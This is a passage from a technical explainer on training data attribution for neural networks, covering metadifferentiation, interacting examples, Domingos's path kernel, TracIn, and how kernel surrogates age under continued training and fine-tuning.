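*MAGIC* fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data to avoid run-to-run noise. The output then depends only on the weights of the training examples, and the method computes its exact derivative with respect to those weights by going backwards through the recorded run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this takes about as much compute as the training itself. One backward pass per query gives a derivative for each training example, and adding up the derivatives of the removed examples predicts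 the effect of removing any subset. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, reports a rank correlation of 0.983 and a linear correlation of 0.979 for this method.

These figures aren't directly comparable with TRAK's scores of 0.2 to 0.6. Park and colleagues predicted the average output over several random seeds after removing half the data, so training noise limited the score any method could reach. The near-perfect result applies to one particular run, which is an advantage here because a surrogate also has to explain one particular network.

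The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the example weights cause small changes in each step. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. It also reports that the quantity carried backwards through the steps can overflow, because nothing rescales it along the way. The formula contains a long product of matrices, which can grow exponentially if many of them amplify the same direction, and this may explain the overflow.

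*Bergson* advises users to choose the method closest to full differentiation that their resources allow. However, SOURCE and MAGIC both need intermediate checkpoints, and the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final parameters, so outsiders can apply these methods only to their own fine-tuning of those models. A kernel surrogate needs only the final checkpoint and the training data.

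### When training examples interact

Even an exact derivative describes only the effect of small changes in the weights. The derivative is 0.023 for each of the two copies, so the output is predicted to fall by 0.045 when both are removed, but it actually falls by 0.952. High correlations on random subsets don't rule out such errors, because a random subset seldom excludes every member of a large redundant group, such as the 50 poisoned images of one class.

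The difficulty isn't specific to derivatives. If z₁ and z₂ are 1 when the corresponding copy is in the training set and 0 when it is not, the output is exactly

0.909z₁ + 0.909z₂ − 0.866z₁z₂

A sum of fixed scores cannot represent the last term. The best additive approximation over the four possible training sets gives each copy a score of 0.476 and adds a constant of 0.216. It predicts 0.216 for the empty set, 0.693 for one copy and 1.169 for two, and each prediction is off by about 0.22.

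Examples can also depend on each other. Suppose a model can answer a question only if it has learned three facts from three documents. Its output is z₁z₂z₃, where zᵢ is 1 if document i is in the training set and 0 otherwise. Removing any one document lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the three removal effects add up to 3, although the output is only 1. For the redundant copies, the removal effects add up to much less than the output.

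Instead of fixed scores, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, fit a function of the whole subset to the results of retraining. One version is a sum of a few products, with one factor for each group of training data:

v(z) = Σᵣ Πⱼ (aᵣⱼ + bᵣⱼzⱼ)

A function of 24 groups can have 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, terms when written out in full. But a question like the three-document one needs only one product, however many documents it involves. Heidari and colleagues proved that a score averaged over m such questions needs at most m products, even when each question depends on many groups.

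They tested the idea on small transformers that had to combine three relations. They divided the training data into 24 groups, some of which taught the same relation, and trained a new transformer from scratch on each observed subset. Their predictors, fitted to 512 subsets, were more accurate on unseen subsets than the alternatives fitted to 1,024, including linear and polynomial datamodels. With 1,024 subsets, their best predictor had 89% less error than the linear datamodel.

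The experimenters designed this task to contain strong interactions, and it involved 24 groups of data, not thousands of individual examples. When they fine-tuned a language model on factual associations, the linear datamodel, which uses fixed scores, predicted 0.579 of the variation in unseen results. Modelling the interactions raised this only to 0.668, recovering about a fifth of the variation that the fixed scores missed.

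## Summing the kernel over the whole of training

A kernel surrogate built at the final checkpoint uses a single tangent kernel, but the network was trained over thousands of steps, and its kernel was different at each one. With a record of those steps, one can add up how much each training example changed the output. This breaks the prediction down by training example without a separate fit. When the steps are small, the breakdown leaves out only the network's output before training.

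### The path kernel

Domingos derived the sum for gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and the parameters move along a smooth curve. At time t, their rate of change is

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) ∇f(xᵢ; θₜ)

where ℓ′ᵢ(t) is the loss derivative on example i at that moment. As in a single small step, the gradients of the query x and the training examples pair up into values of Kₜ, the tangent kernel at time t:

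df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

Integrating from the start of training to its end at time T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Here f₀ is the function the network computed before training. The term for example i, including its minus sign, is that example's path contribution. It is large if the network made large errors on the example while the example's gradient resembled the query's. A varying learning rate enters as an extra factor inside the integral, according to *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026).

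In the earlier network f(x) = θ₁θ₂x, training on one example with input 1 and target 3 raised the output at x = 5 from 5 to 15. The example's path contribution is therefore 10, and the remaining 5 is the untrained network's output.

To turn the sum into something like a kernel machine, Domingos defined the path kernel, which accumulates the tangent kernel over training:

K_path(x, x′) = ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, x′) dt

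He then multiplied and divided each term by it:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) K_path(x, xᵢ), with aᵢ(x) = −∫ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / K_path(x, xᵢ)

The weight aᵢ(x) is an average of the negative loss derivative over training, in which the moments with larger kernel values count for more.

### Weights that depend on the query

In its discussion of Domingos's theorem, *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) defines an ordinary kernel machine by a kernel and a fixed set of coefficients. Domingos's coefficients vary with the query because the average in aᵢ(x) depends on it.

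Suppose the loss derivative on example i is −2 during the first unit of training time and −0.5 during the second. One query has a kernel value with the example of 1 in the first period and 0 in the second, and another query has 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Both queries have a path kernel value of 1 with the example, but the example contributes 2 to the first query's output and 0.5 to the second query's, so no single weight on the path kernel can produce both contributions.

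If the weights may vary freely with the query, almost any function can be written as a kernel machine, so the form alone gives no information about a model. For any function f and any kernel K that is never zero, setting a(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) gives f(x) = a(x)K(x, x₁), a kernel machine with one training example. Domingos's theorem is therefore informative because of its specific formula for the weights.

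Domingos acknowledges that the weights and the bias depend on the query. He argues that the weights still resemble those of a support vector machine, since examples to which the loss is more sensitive get larger weights. He also offers a version that moves the loss derivative inside the kernel, which makes every weight −1. But this function multiplies the similarity by the loss derivative for only one of its two inputs, so swapping them can change its value, and it can't be an inner product. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, make the same objection to *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, which puts the size of the loss derivative inside the kernel.

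The path contributions still add up to the change in the output, but these points weaken the conclusions that Domingos drew from calling the result a kernel machine. He describes kernel machines as simply memorising the data, and takes the theorem to cast doubt on the view that deep networks discover new representations. However, the path kernel is a product of training, and Fort and colleagues' freezing experiments showed that the kernels along the path improve as the network learns. Representation learning helps form the path kernel, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt that it happens.

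The path kernel also isn't a stable measure of similarity, because it keeps growing if training continues after the network has stopped changing, while the weights shrink to compensate. Incudini, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *The Quantum Path Kernel*, point out that when training converges quickly, many nearly identical late kernels can outweigh the earlier ones. They averaged the tangent kernels of small simulated quantum neural networks over training and used the average in a support vector machine with newly fitted weights. The result is a true kernel machine, but it no longer equals the network it came from. Anyone using it to explain that network would have to test how well the two agree, as with other surrogates.

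### Steps of finite size

Real training takes finite steps. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, write the trained network's output as the initial output plus the change at every step, and replace each change with its linear approximation:

f_T(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σₜ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁)·(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

For stochastic gradient descent, splitting each parameter change among the examples in the batch gives Domingos's sum, with a sum over training steps in place of the integral. This approximation assumes much less than linearising the network once at its initial parameters, because the gradient only has to stay constant during each step.

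They measured the error on a three-layer ReLU network with 200 units per layer, trained with a squared loss to tell 3s from 5s on 1,000 MNIST images. The error was the absolute difference between the model's output and the network's, averaged over 1,000 test images. With small learning rates it was negligible, and orders of magnitude smaller than the error of the single linearisation. It grew with the learning rate. AdamW needed a lower learning rate than plain gradient descent for the same quality, because it rescales the gradients and so takes larger steps.

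With a squared loss, the same sum can be rearranged into a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term from the initial outputs, which divides the prediction differently. In the earlier model f(x) = θx, which started at θ = 0.5, the original sum attributed 1.5 of the output of 2 to the training example and the rest to the initial function. The rearranged sum attributes the full 2 to the label and nothing to the initial output. The results differ because the path contribution depends on the error, which is the target minus the current output, and the rearrangement traces that current output back to the labels and the initial outputs. So even a complete record of training allows more than one breakdown of the prediction.

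Bell and colleagues remove the approximation error altogether. A gradient step moves the parameters in a straight line from θₛ to θₛ₊₁. The training gradients at the start of the step set the direction, and they stay fixed while the query's gradient changes along the line. Averaging the query's gradient over the line gives the exact change in the output:

fₛ₊₁(x) − fₛ(x) = −η Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(s) ⟨∫₀¹ ∇f(x; θₛ + u(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)) du, ∇f(xᵢ; θₛ)⟩

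The two-parameter example confirms this. The first step moves both parameters from 1 to 1.02, so the query's gradient at x = 5 goes from (5, 5) to (5.1, 5.1) and averages (5.05, 5.05). The inner product of this average with the training gradient (1, 1) is 10.1. Multiplying by the learning rate of 0.01 and the error of 2 gives the actual rise of 0.202, compared with 0.2 from the linear formula.

### When the exact sum is a kernel machine

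This formula treats its two inputs differently, since it averages the gradient for only one of them. To recover a symmetric kernel, Bell and colleagues label every input as a training input or a query. Training inputs always use the gradient at the start of the step, and queries use the gradient at each point along it. The result, which they call the exact path kernel, is a valid kernel, but it can be discontinuous because the same image has different features as a query than as a training input.

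The output is then a sum of kernel machines, one per training step. It reduces to a single kernel machine under these conditions:

- Gradient descent uses the full training set and a fixed learning rate.
- The untrained network gives the same output for every input. Setting the last layer's weights to zero achieves this, since every class then gets equal probability.
- The loss derivative on each example stays constant throughout training.

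A network that learns can still meet the last condition, because the loss derivative depends on what counts as the output. If an example's correct class has probability p, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss is p − 1 with respect to that class's logit and −1/p with respect to p, the output Domingos uses for classifiers. With respect to log p, it is always −1. Bell and colleagues therefore count the final log-softmax, which converts logits to log-probabilities, as part of the network.

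Using the log-probability as the output moves the error into the kernel. In a two-class network with one logit, the gradient of log p for an example of class 1 is (1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. When p reaches 0.999, the example's features are a thousandth the size of the logit's gradient, so examples with equal weights can still have very unequal effects. The contributions also add up to a log-probability instead of a logit. Squared error has no output that works this way, and Bell and colleagues leave the result as a sum over steps.

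The other conditions are easier to relax if one only wants the exact sum. Bell and colleagues extend it to random batches, varying learning rates and other first-order optimisers, as long as each update is a combination of training gradients. They leave open whether it extends to higher-order optimisers.

They first drew 1,000 points from each of three Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions and trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to separate them. With 100 evaluations of the query's gradient per step, the kernel reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. They then trained a convolutional network on MNIST, saved the parameters after every step, and tried 1, 10 and 200 evaluations per step. The kernel's accuracy was very sensitive to this number, and a single evaluation, which corresponds to the earlier discretised path kernels, was not enough for an accurate match. This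 is consistent with Jeffares and colleagues' small errors, because the error of a single evaluation depends on the learning rate and the network.

The exact sum has to match the network by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so a match to machine precision is less impressive than a high tau for Engel and colleagues' fitted surrogates, which could have failed. The experiment checks the implementation and the number of evaluations needed, but it can't show that the sum divides the output among the examples correctly.

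How a change in output is divided among training examples depends on a choice of path between the old and new parameters, which is a convention. Bell and colleagues note that the straight line is not the only valid path, and that changing the parameters one at a time would produce equivalent outputs. The two paths can assign different contributions. Suppose the output on a query is θ₁θ₂, and in one large step example A moves θ₁ from 1 to 2 while example B moves θ₂ from 1 to 2. The output rises by 3. Along the straight line, the average gradient is (1.5, 1.5), so each example contributes 1.5. If θ₁ moves first, A contributes 1 and B contributes 2. The difference shrinks with the step size, so it matters little when the steps are small.

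In the Gaussian problem, Bell and colleagues also found that kernel values were not proportional to the distance between points, and that distance was a poor guide to which training points mattered. The kernel's predictions became more confident farther from the training data in most directions. Domingos had expected networks to fail far from the nearest training example, as kernel estimators do in high-dimensional spaces. Points near the decision boundaries had slightly more weight than others in their class, which Bell and colleagues attribute to late training, when only the remaining errors produce large gradients.

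### Contributions by example and by step

Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, gives up the requirement that the result be a kernel machine. He keeps the initial output f₀(x), drops the distinction between training inputs and queries, and sums the exact changes over all steps. The function that pairs the query with a training example is no longer symmetric, but it is now continuous, and the loss and initial output need no special properties. Each term belongs to one example at one step, so the sum shows when and by how much each example affected the prediction.

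Therefore, if a query's gradient is orthogonal to every training gradient throughout training, training does not change the network's output for that query. Bell uses this to interpret methods that detect unfamiliar inputs from their gradients.

He also differentiates the sum with respect to the pixels of the training images to find how many directions in input space matter to a prediction. Around individual test images, 95% of the variation lay in about 94 directions for MNIST (12% of the input dimension) and 1,064 for CIFAR (34%). The calculation measures only the direct effect of the pixels, because it holds the parameters at every step fixed, while changing a training image would also change all the later parameters. Measuring that indirect effect requires methods that differentiate through training.

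### TracIn and a handful of checkpoints

Saving every step is rarely practical. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which starts from a similar sum but keeps only some of its terms. It tracks the loss on the query instead of an output. If each step uses one training example, the full sum credits that example with the whole drop in the query's loss during the step, and the scores add up exactly to the initial loss minus the final loss. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls this assumption unrealistic because training on one example at a time would be far too slow.

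For batches, Pruthi and colleagues use the first-order approximation, which gives each example in the batch its own term. They then keep only a few saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(xᵢ, x) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θₖ)·∇ℓ(x; θₖ)

where ηₖ is the learning rate before checkpoint k. The derivation assumes that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints and that the learning rate is constant in between. Each product stands in for the step at which the example was actually used.

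They tested both approximations on MNIST with a network of 240,000 parameters. For 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978, so the linear approximation was good. Using only some of the checkpoints lost more accuracy. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint, and adding checkpoints improved the match, especially those from periods when the loss was falling fast. Late in training the loss gradients are small, so the last checkpoint carries little information about how the network learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

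Scores from different checkpoints also highlight different examples. Pruthi and colleagues trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 after changing the labels of 10% of the training images, then ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. With nine checkpoints and only the last layer, TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions and Representer Point Selection. The epoch 30 scores were better at finding mislabelled deer and frogs, while the epoch 150 scores were better at finding mislabelled trucks. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the network learns different classes at different times.

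### The initial output

No path sum attributes the untrained network's output to the training examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares TracIn to integrated gradients, which divides a prediction among input features relative to a baseline input. TracIn's baseline is the loss of the randomly initialised network, so its contributions explain only the difference from that loss.

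This remainder may be minor for a network trained from scratch with small initial parameters, but in fine-tuning it can be most of the output. If a language model keeps its output layer when it is fine-tuned, f₀(x) is the pre-trained model's output, and the path contributions cover only the change since then. A kernel surrogate fitted to the fine-tuning examples divides its whole output among them, including the part that comes from what the network learned in pre-training.

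Weight decay adds another unassigned term, because it changes the output at every step without involving any training example. Domingos puts this term in the bias. For homogeneous networks, however, its effect is simply to shrink the output at a rate of λL, and solving the equation for df/dt gives

f_T(x) = e^(−λLT) f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λL(T−t)) ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

The contributions of the initial output and the early steps decay exponentially. If the network settles at a stationary point and stays there, the integral for example i approaches −ℓ′ᵢK(x, xᵢ)/(λL), where K is the after kernel. Under these conditions, the discounted path sum agrees term by term with the earlier exact sum at the final checkpoint.

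### What the methods need and where they disagree

| Method | Saved parameters | Batch order | Optimiser details | What the terms add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel surrogate | Final checkpoint | No | No | The surrogate's logit |
| TracIn with checkpoints | A few | No | Learning rates | Roughly the drop in the query's loss |
| Telescoping model | Every step | Yes | Full update rule | Roughly the output minus the initial output |
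| Exact path sum | Every step | Yes | Full update rule | Exactly the output minus the initial output |

The update rule matters because a step often depends on more than the current batch. With momentum, an example's gradient keeps moving the parameters for many steps after its batch, and the sum needs a term for each of these movements. Adam's rescaling depends on the gradients of all recent examples, so each example's share of an update also depends on the others.

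An exact sum also takes far more computation than a kernel surrogate. Pruthi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 270 epochs with batches of 1,000, or 13,500 steps. They used nine checkpoints, but an exact sum would need all 13,500 sets of parameters. With 200 evaluations per step, one output on one query would take 2.7 million gradients, a fifth of the 13.5 million example gradients computed in training. The sum would also require recomputing the training gradients for every example in every batch. A kernel surrogate needs one gradient per class for each input, at one set of parameters.

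Nobody seems to have compared a fitted surrogate's contributions with the path contributions for the same network. The nearest evidence is Pruthi and colleagues' finding that the last checkpoint tracks the full sum poorly. That finding applies less to a fitted surrogate, because the surrogate uses output gradients, which don't vanish as the loss falls. Tsai and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the two kinds of contribution differ, since weights accumulated over training predicted the effects of removing examples better than weights from the end.

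Summing the kernel over training and fitting a surrogate with the after kernel can attribute the same prediction to training examples very differently. Suppose the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x starts at θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 and has two identical training examples, A and B, both with input 1 and target 3. If training uses only A until the output reaches 3 and then switches to B, the loss derivative on B is already zero. At x = 1, the path contributions are therefore 2 from A and 0 from B, and the remaining 1 comes from the initial output. A surrogate with the after kernel, fitted from zero without a bias, attributes 1.5 to each example.

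The path sum correctly credits A with the whole effect in this run, but a different order would have given the credit to B. Pruthi and colleagues see this dependence on order as a flaw in the idealised score, and regard their checkpoint version as an improvement because it ignores the order in which the run visited its examples. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether one wants to explain this particular network or what the training data tend to produce.

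## Explaining a checkpoint when training continues

A kernel surrogate describes a network at one set of parameters, but developers often keep training the network after building the surrogate, for example by running more epochs, adding data or fine-tuning on a new task. How misleading the old surrogate becomes depends on what the extra training changed.

### What goes out of date

Further training can make the surrogate's weights, its kernel and its list of examples out of date.

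A surrogate's weights can go out of date even if the kernel never changes. Suppose the model f(x) = θx starts at θ = 0 and trains on one example with input 1 and target 2. Its kernel is xx′ throughout. The example contributes 1 to the output at x = 1 when θ = 1, and 2 when θ = 2, so a surrogate fitted to the model's outputs would have a weight of 1 at the earlier checkpoint and 2 at the later one. A surrogate fitted to the labels, the main method of Engel and colleagues, would have a weight of 2 at both checkpoints, because the network affects such a fit only through the kernel. It would therefore match the trained model but not the half-trained one.

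A change in the kernel can alter an explanation while the outputs stay the same. Suppose the training set is one dog and one cat, and a surrogate without a bias must give a dog logit of 1 on the dog and 0 on the cat. Each image has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other, so the weights are 5.26 for the dog and −4.74 for the cat. On the dog image, the dog contributes 5.26 and the cat −4.26. If further training lowers the similarity to 0.6, refitting the surrogate changes these contributions to 1.56 and −0.56. The logit is still 1, but the explanation has changed from two large opposing contributions to a smaller pair in which the dog's dominates. The old weights can't be reused with the new kernel, because they would give a logit of 2.42 on the dog image.

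A surrogate's list of training examples goes out of date when the network trains on new data. Suppose the two-parameter network f(x) = θ₁θ₂x has fitted example A, with input 1 and target 3, and then trains on example B alone, with input 1 and target 5, until its output at x = 1 is 5. The old surrogate attributes an output of 3 to A and has no term for B. A new surrogate fitted only to B attributes all 5 to B, including the 3 that the network had already learned from A. A surrogate fitted to both examples outputs 4, the average of their labels, which matches neither checkpoint because the fit does not account for the order of training.

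### Predicting the next steps from the old kernel

The formula for one gradient step still holds at the old checkpoint, whichever examples the step uses, with that checkpoint's tangent kernel K* in the sum. Adding −ηℓ′ᵢ to the weight of example i whenever a step uses it can therefore keep an explanation current for a while, with new examples starting at a weight of zero. In the two-parameter network, the kernel is 6xx′ and the loss derivative is −2 when training on B begins. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that the output at x = 1 will rise by 0.12, and the actual rise is 0.1212.

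Updating a surrogate's weights in this way requires raw tangent kernel values for every pair of classes. It doesn't work for Engel and colleagues' surrogates, because their normalised trace kernel leaves out the gradient lengths and the off-diagonal entries. Momentum and weight decay also change the output in ways that the formula omits.

The error from a single step grows with the square of the step size, so a learning rate of 0.1 would make it 100 times as large. Over many small steps, the error comes from the drift of the kernel. Subtracting the prediction from the exact sum over training leaves

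error = −Σᵢ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ(t) [Kₜ(x, xᵢ) − K*(x, xᵢ)] dt

where t = 0 is the old checkpoint. Each example's error is the product of its loss derivative and the change in its kernel value, added up over time. If the network already fits an example, a change in its kernel value therefore has little effect on the prediction. New data are the harder case, because their loss derivatives start out large and they may also move the kernel quickly. As the two-parameter network learns B, its kernel value K(1, 1) grows from 6 to 10. Combining the real loss derivatives with the old kernel gives a total rise of 1.53 instead of 2.

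Linearised training also uses the old kernel, but it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the checkpoint and trains that model on its own errors. In the example, the linear model keeps learning until its output is 5, so B's contribution reaches the full 2. Larger weights make up for the kernel values that are too small. A frozen kernel can therefore lead to a good model even when it fails to track the network step by step.

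### Freezing the kernel at a chosen epoch

Fort and colleagues froze the kernel of a ResNet20 after 30 to 90 epochs of a 200-epoch run and reached about the same test error as full training. They then trained the linearised network for 200 epochs and reported its lowest test error during that stage, which slightly favours the frozen kernel.

The gap between frozen and ordinary training could have come from the change in the kernel or from the size of the steps. To separate the two, Fort and colleagues also continued the real network from each checkpoint with a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the original, until it converged. For checkpoints from the first few epochs, the real network still reached a lower error than the frozen one. For later checkpoints, the two errors were about equal. So after the first few epochs, the checkpoint's kernel is a reasonable guide to the error that further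 training can reach with small steps, but it may not be if the learning rate stays high.

For a WideResNet, a wider variant of the same architecture, the linearised model improved as usual with later checkpoints, but putting its trained parameters back into the real network didn't improve the network's accuracy at all. The linear model had found a parameter change that worked only in the linear approximation.

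Even an ideal method could not predict every output of the later network from the checkpoint alone. Fort and colleagues copied a network partway through training, then continued training the two copies on different random batches. When they split the copies after the first two or three epochs, both ended in the same region of low loss, meaning that the error didn't rise along the straight line between their parameters. The copies still disagreed on some test images, though less so the later they were split. A surrogate of the old checkpoint can't be expected to match the continued network more closely than two such continuations match each other.

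Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, ran a similar experiment with two versions of the linear model. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for up to 100 epochs, froze the kernel, and trained for another 100 epochs. One version kept the checkpoint's output and learned a correction to it. The other, which they call centred, dropped that output, so its predictions started at zero and came only from the frozen kernel and the new fit. The centred version is closer to a kernel surrogate, which also has to build its whole output from kernel values.

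On CIFAR-10, the centred model reached 34.11% accuracy with the kernel from before training and 85.06% with the kernel from epoch 100, so most of what the network had learned about telling the classes apart was in its kernel. But the centred model did not behave like the network. When Loo and colleagues altered test images slightly to cause errors, the fully trained network got almost none of them right, while the centred model with the epoch-100 kernel got 41.41% right, with a variation of 9.75 points between runs. Images designed to fool the centred model also transferred poorly to the fully trained network, whereas images designed to fool the version that kept the checkpoint's output transferred about as well as those made from the network itself. The attack was built for ordinary networks, so it may overstate how robust the centred model is, but the poor transfer still suggests that the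 two models rely on different features.

This favours explaining the change since a checkpoint over explaining the whole output. At least by these tests, the checkpoint's output plus a kernel correction stays close to the real network. A kernel machine fitted from zero can be accurate and still make different decisions near a test image. Engel and colleagues also found a mismatch, but in the opposite direction, as their surrogates were easier to fool than their networks.

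### When a small change in the kernel matters

To measure how far a kernel has moved, both groups use the kernel distance

S = 1 − Σᵢⱼ K₁(xᵢ, xⱼ) K₂(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is 0 when one matrix is a multiple of the other, so it ignores changes in overall size. On 500 training images, Loo and colleagues found that the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs.

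A kernel that has settled can start changing again. In one run, a network trained normally for 50 epochs and then switched to adversarial training, which uses images altered to raise the loss. The kernel changed again, although much less than in the first epochs, and settled in a different place. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) notes that earlier studies of adversarial training looked only at the kernel's early stage, although it can keep changing as training continues. A stable kernel is therefore stronger evidence that the kernel will stay stable under more training of the same kind than under training on a new task or with a new objective.

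Small distances can also be misleading. Loo and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs, reaching 78.33% accuracy on ordinary images and 48.73% on altered ones. They then continued training on ordinary images in several ways. All the versions subtracted the original network's output. Some kept batch normalisation's old running averages of the activations' statistics, while others updated them.

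| Continued training | Batch averages | Kernel distance | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen kernel | Fixed | 0 | 81.73 | 62.09 |
| Ordinary steps, learning rate 0.0001 | Fixed | 0.014 | 82.11 | 44.99 |
| Ordinary steps, learning rate 0.01 | Fixed | 0.029 | 82.21 | 44.39 |
| Frozen parameter gradients | Updated | 0.0012 | 30.80 | 19.45 |
| Ordinary steps, learning rate 0.0001 | Updated | 0.0228 | 52.46 | 20.91 |
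| Ordinary steps, learning rate 0.01 | Updated | 0.0624 | 43.22 | 14.28 |

With fixed averages, the larger learning rate doubled the kernel distance, and all three versions had nearly the same ordinary accuracy. Yet a distance of only 0.014 accompanied a 17-point loss of accuracy on altered images. In the fourth row, the distance was a tenth of that, but ordinary accuracy fell by more than half. Accuracy with updated averages varied by up to 18 points between runs, so those rows show only that the averages matter a great deal. Someone who continues training a network with batch normalisation should save the averages along with the parameters, because the gradients depend on both.

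The dog and cat example shows why a small kernel distance can hide a large change in an explanation. When the two images' similarity fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the kernel distance was only 0.018, but the dog's contribution fell by 70%. The fit divides the output using the difference between the images' kernel rows, and this difference can change a lot while the matrix as a whole stays nearly the same.

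### Does the pre-trained kernel describe fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is the most common kind of continued training, and it usually involves a new task and new data. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether a single kernel computed beforehand can describe fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa-base, a language model pre-trained to fill in missing words, on 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. They repeated each test on five random training sets.

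Most of their tests turned the task into filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank, and compared the model's logits for "great" and "terrible". They trained a kernel machine using the pre-trained network's tangent kernel and compared its accuracy with that of fine-tuning by gradient descent. The table shows some of the results with 64 examples per class.

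| Task | Fine-tuned network (%) | Pre-trained kernel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subj, subjective or objective sentences | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| AG News, topic of a news article | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC, type of question | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues conclude that the kernel solves 12 of the 14 tasks about as well as fine-tuning does. Accuracy alone doesn't show that fine-tuning follows the kernel, so they added two tests. The linear approximation at the pre-trained parameters had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to be less than 2.0. Eight tasks consistently passed all the tests.

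These thresholds are hand-chosen and loose for the purpose of explanation. A linear model may recover only half the improvement, and a kernel entry that doubles has a relative change of only 1.0. Passing the tests makes it plausible that the pre-trained kernel can explain what fine-tuning changed, but it doesn't show how accurate the individual contributions would be.

The wording of the prompt seems to explain many of the failures. For TREC, the prompt was only a colon between the blank and the question, which gives the model little indication of the task. Their theory, for very wide networks, predicts that the kernel stays fixed when the new task is a special case of what the model learned in pre-training, because the network then starts with small errors and hardly has to change. When fine-tuning used a new output layer instead of a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning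 on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3. Engel and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT with a new last layer, for ten epochs on thousands of sentences, so there is little reason to expect the kernel from before fine-tuning to explain their networks.

The learning rate also mattered. On AG News, the kernel solved the task, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser did not follow the kernel. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would also have solved the task, but that the best-performing rate was larger and led to more complicated changes.

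Adam needs a different kernel altogether. Early in training it behaves roughly like a method that moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. If a step uses one example x′, the output on x changes by

Δf(x) ≈ −η sign(ℓ′) ⟨∇f(x), sign(∇f(x′))⟩

The formula drops the size of the loss derivative, so an example that the network nearly fits can move the output as much as one it gets badly wrong. It treats x and x′ differently, so it isn't a true kernel, although a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients did about as well on most tasks. It doesn't extend easily to attribution within a batch, because the sign of a summed gradient isn't the sum of the examples' signs. Malladi and colleagues also cite a result that no kernel describes later training with Adam when batches are large.

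They draw a more encouraging conclusion about LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters by freezing each weight matrix and learning a product of two thin matrices added to it. One thin matrix starts with random values and the other at zero, so at first only the zero matrix has a nonzero gradient, which is a random projection of the full gradient. If the thin matrices are large enough, this projection nearly preserves the kernel. A kernel computed from all the parameters should then also describe LoRA fine-tuning with gradient descent, if ordinary fine-tuning follows the kernel.

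### A check with two checkpoints

These experiments measure accuracy, robustness and movement of the kernel, but none tracks how the contributions of individual training examples change between checkpoints. Engel and colleagues fitted surrogates only to trained networks, and suggested computing the kernel at several points in training as future work. The closest evidence comes from Pruthi and colleagues, whose gradient scores picked out mislabelled images of different classes at epochs 30 and 150. However, a user can measure the change directly for a particular network.

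The first step is to compute the same kernel at the old and new checkpoints, on the same training and test inputs. If the kernel uses random projection, both checkpoints need the same projection matrix, or projection noise will be mistaken for a change in the network. A large distance between the two kernels is then a clear warning that the old explanation may no longer apply, but a small distance is only weak evidence that it still does.

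Next, the user fits a surrogate at each checkpoint, with the same targets, starting weights and penalty. Both fits should start from zero, because the kernel may leave part of the weights undetermined. Kendall's tau on held-out inputs separates several questions:

| Tau between | What a low value means |
|---|---|
| Old surrogate and old network | The original explanation was already poor |
| New surrogate and new network | Refitting has not produced a good explanation either |
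| Old surrogate and new network | The old explanation no longer reproduces the outputs |
| Old network and new network | The network's own outputs have moved |

The old surrogate still works as a model of the new network's outputs if it agrees with them almost as well as the new surrogate does. Tau can miss changed answers, so the user should also list the inputs on which the old surrogate and the new network give different answers. For those inputs, an old explanation explains an answer that the new network doesn't give.

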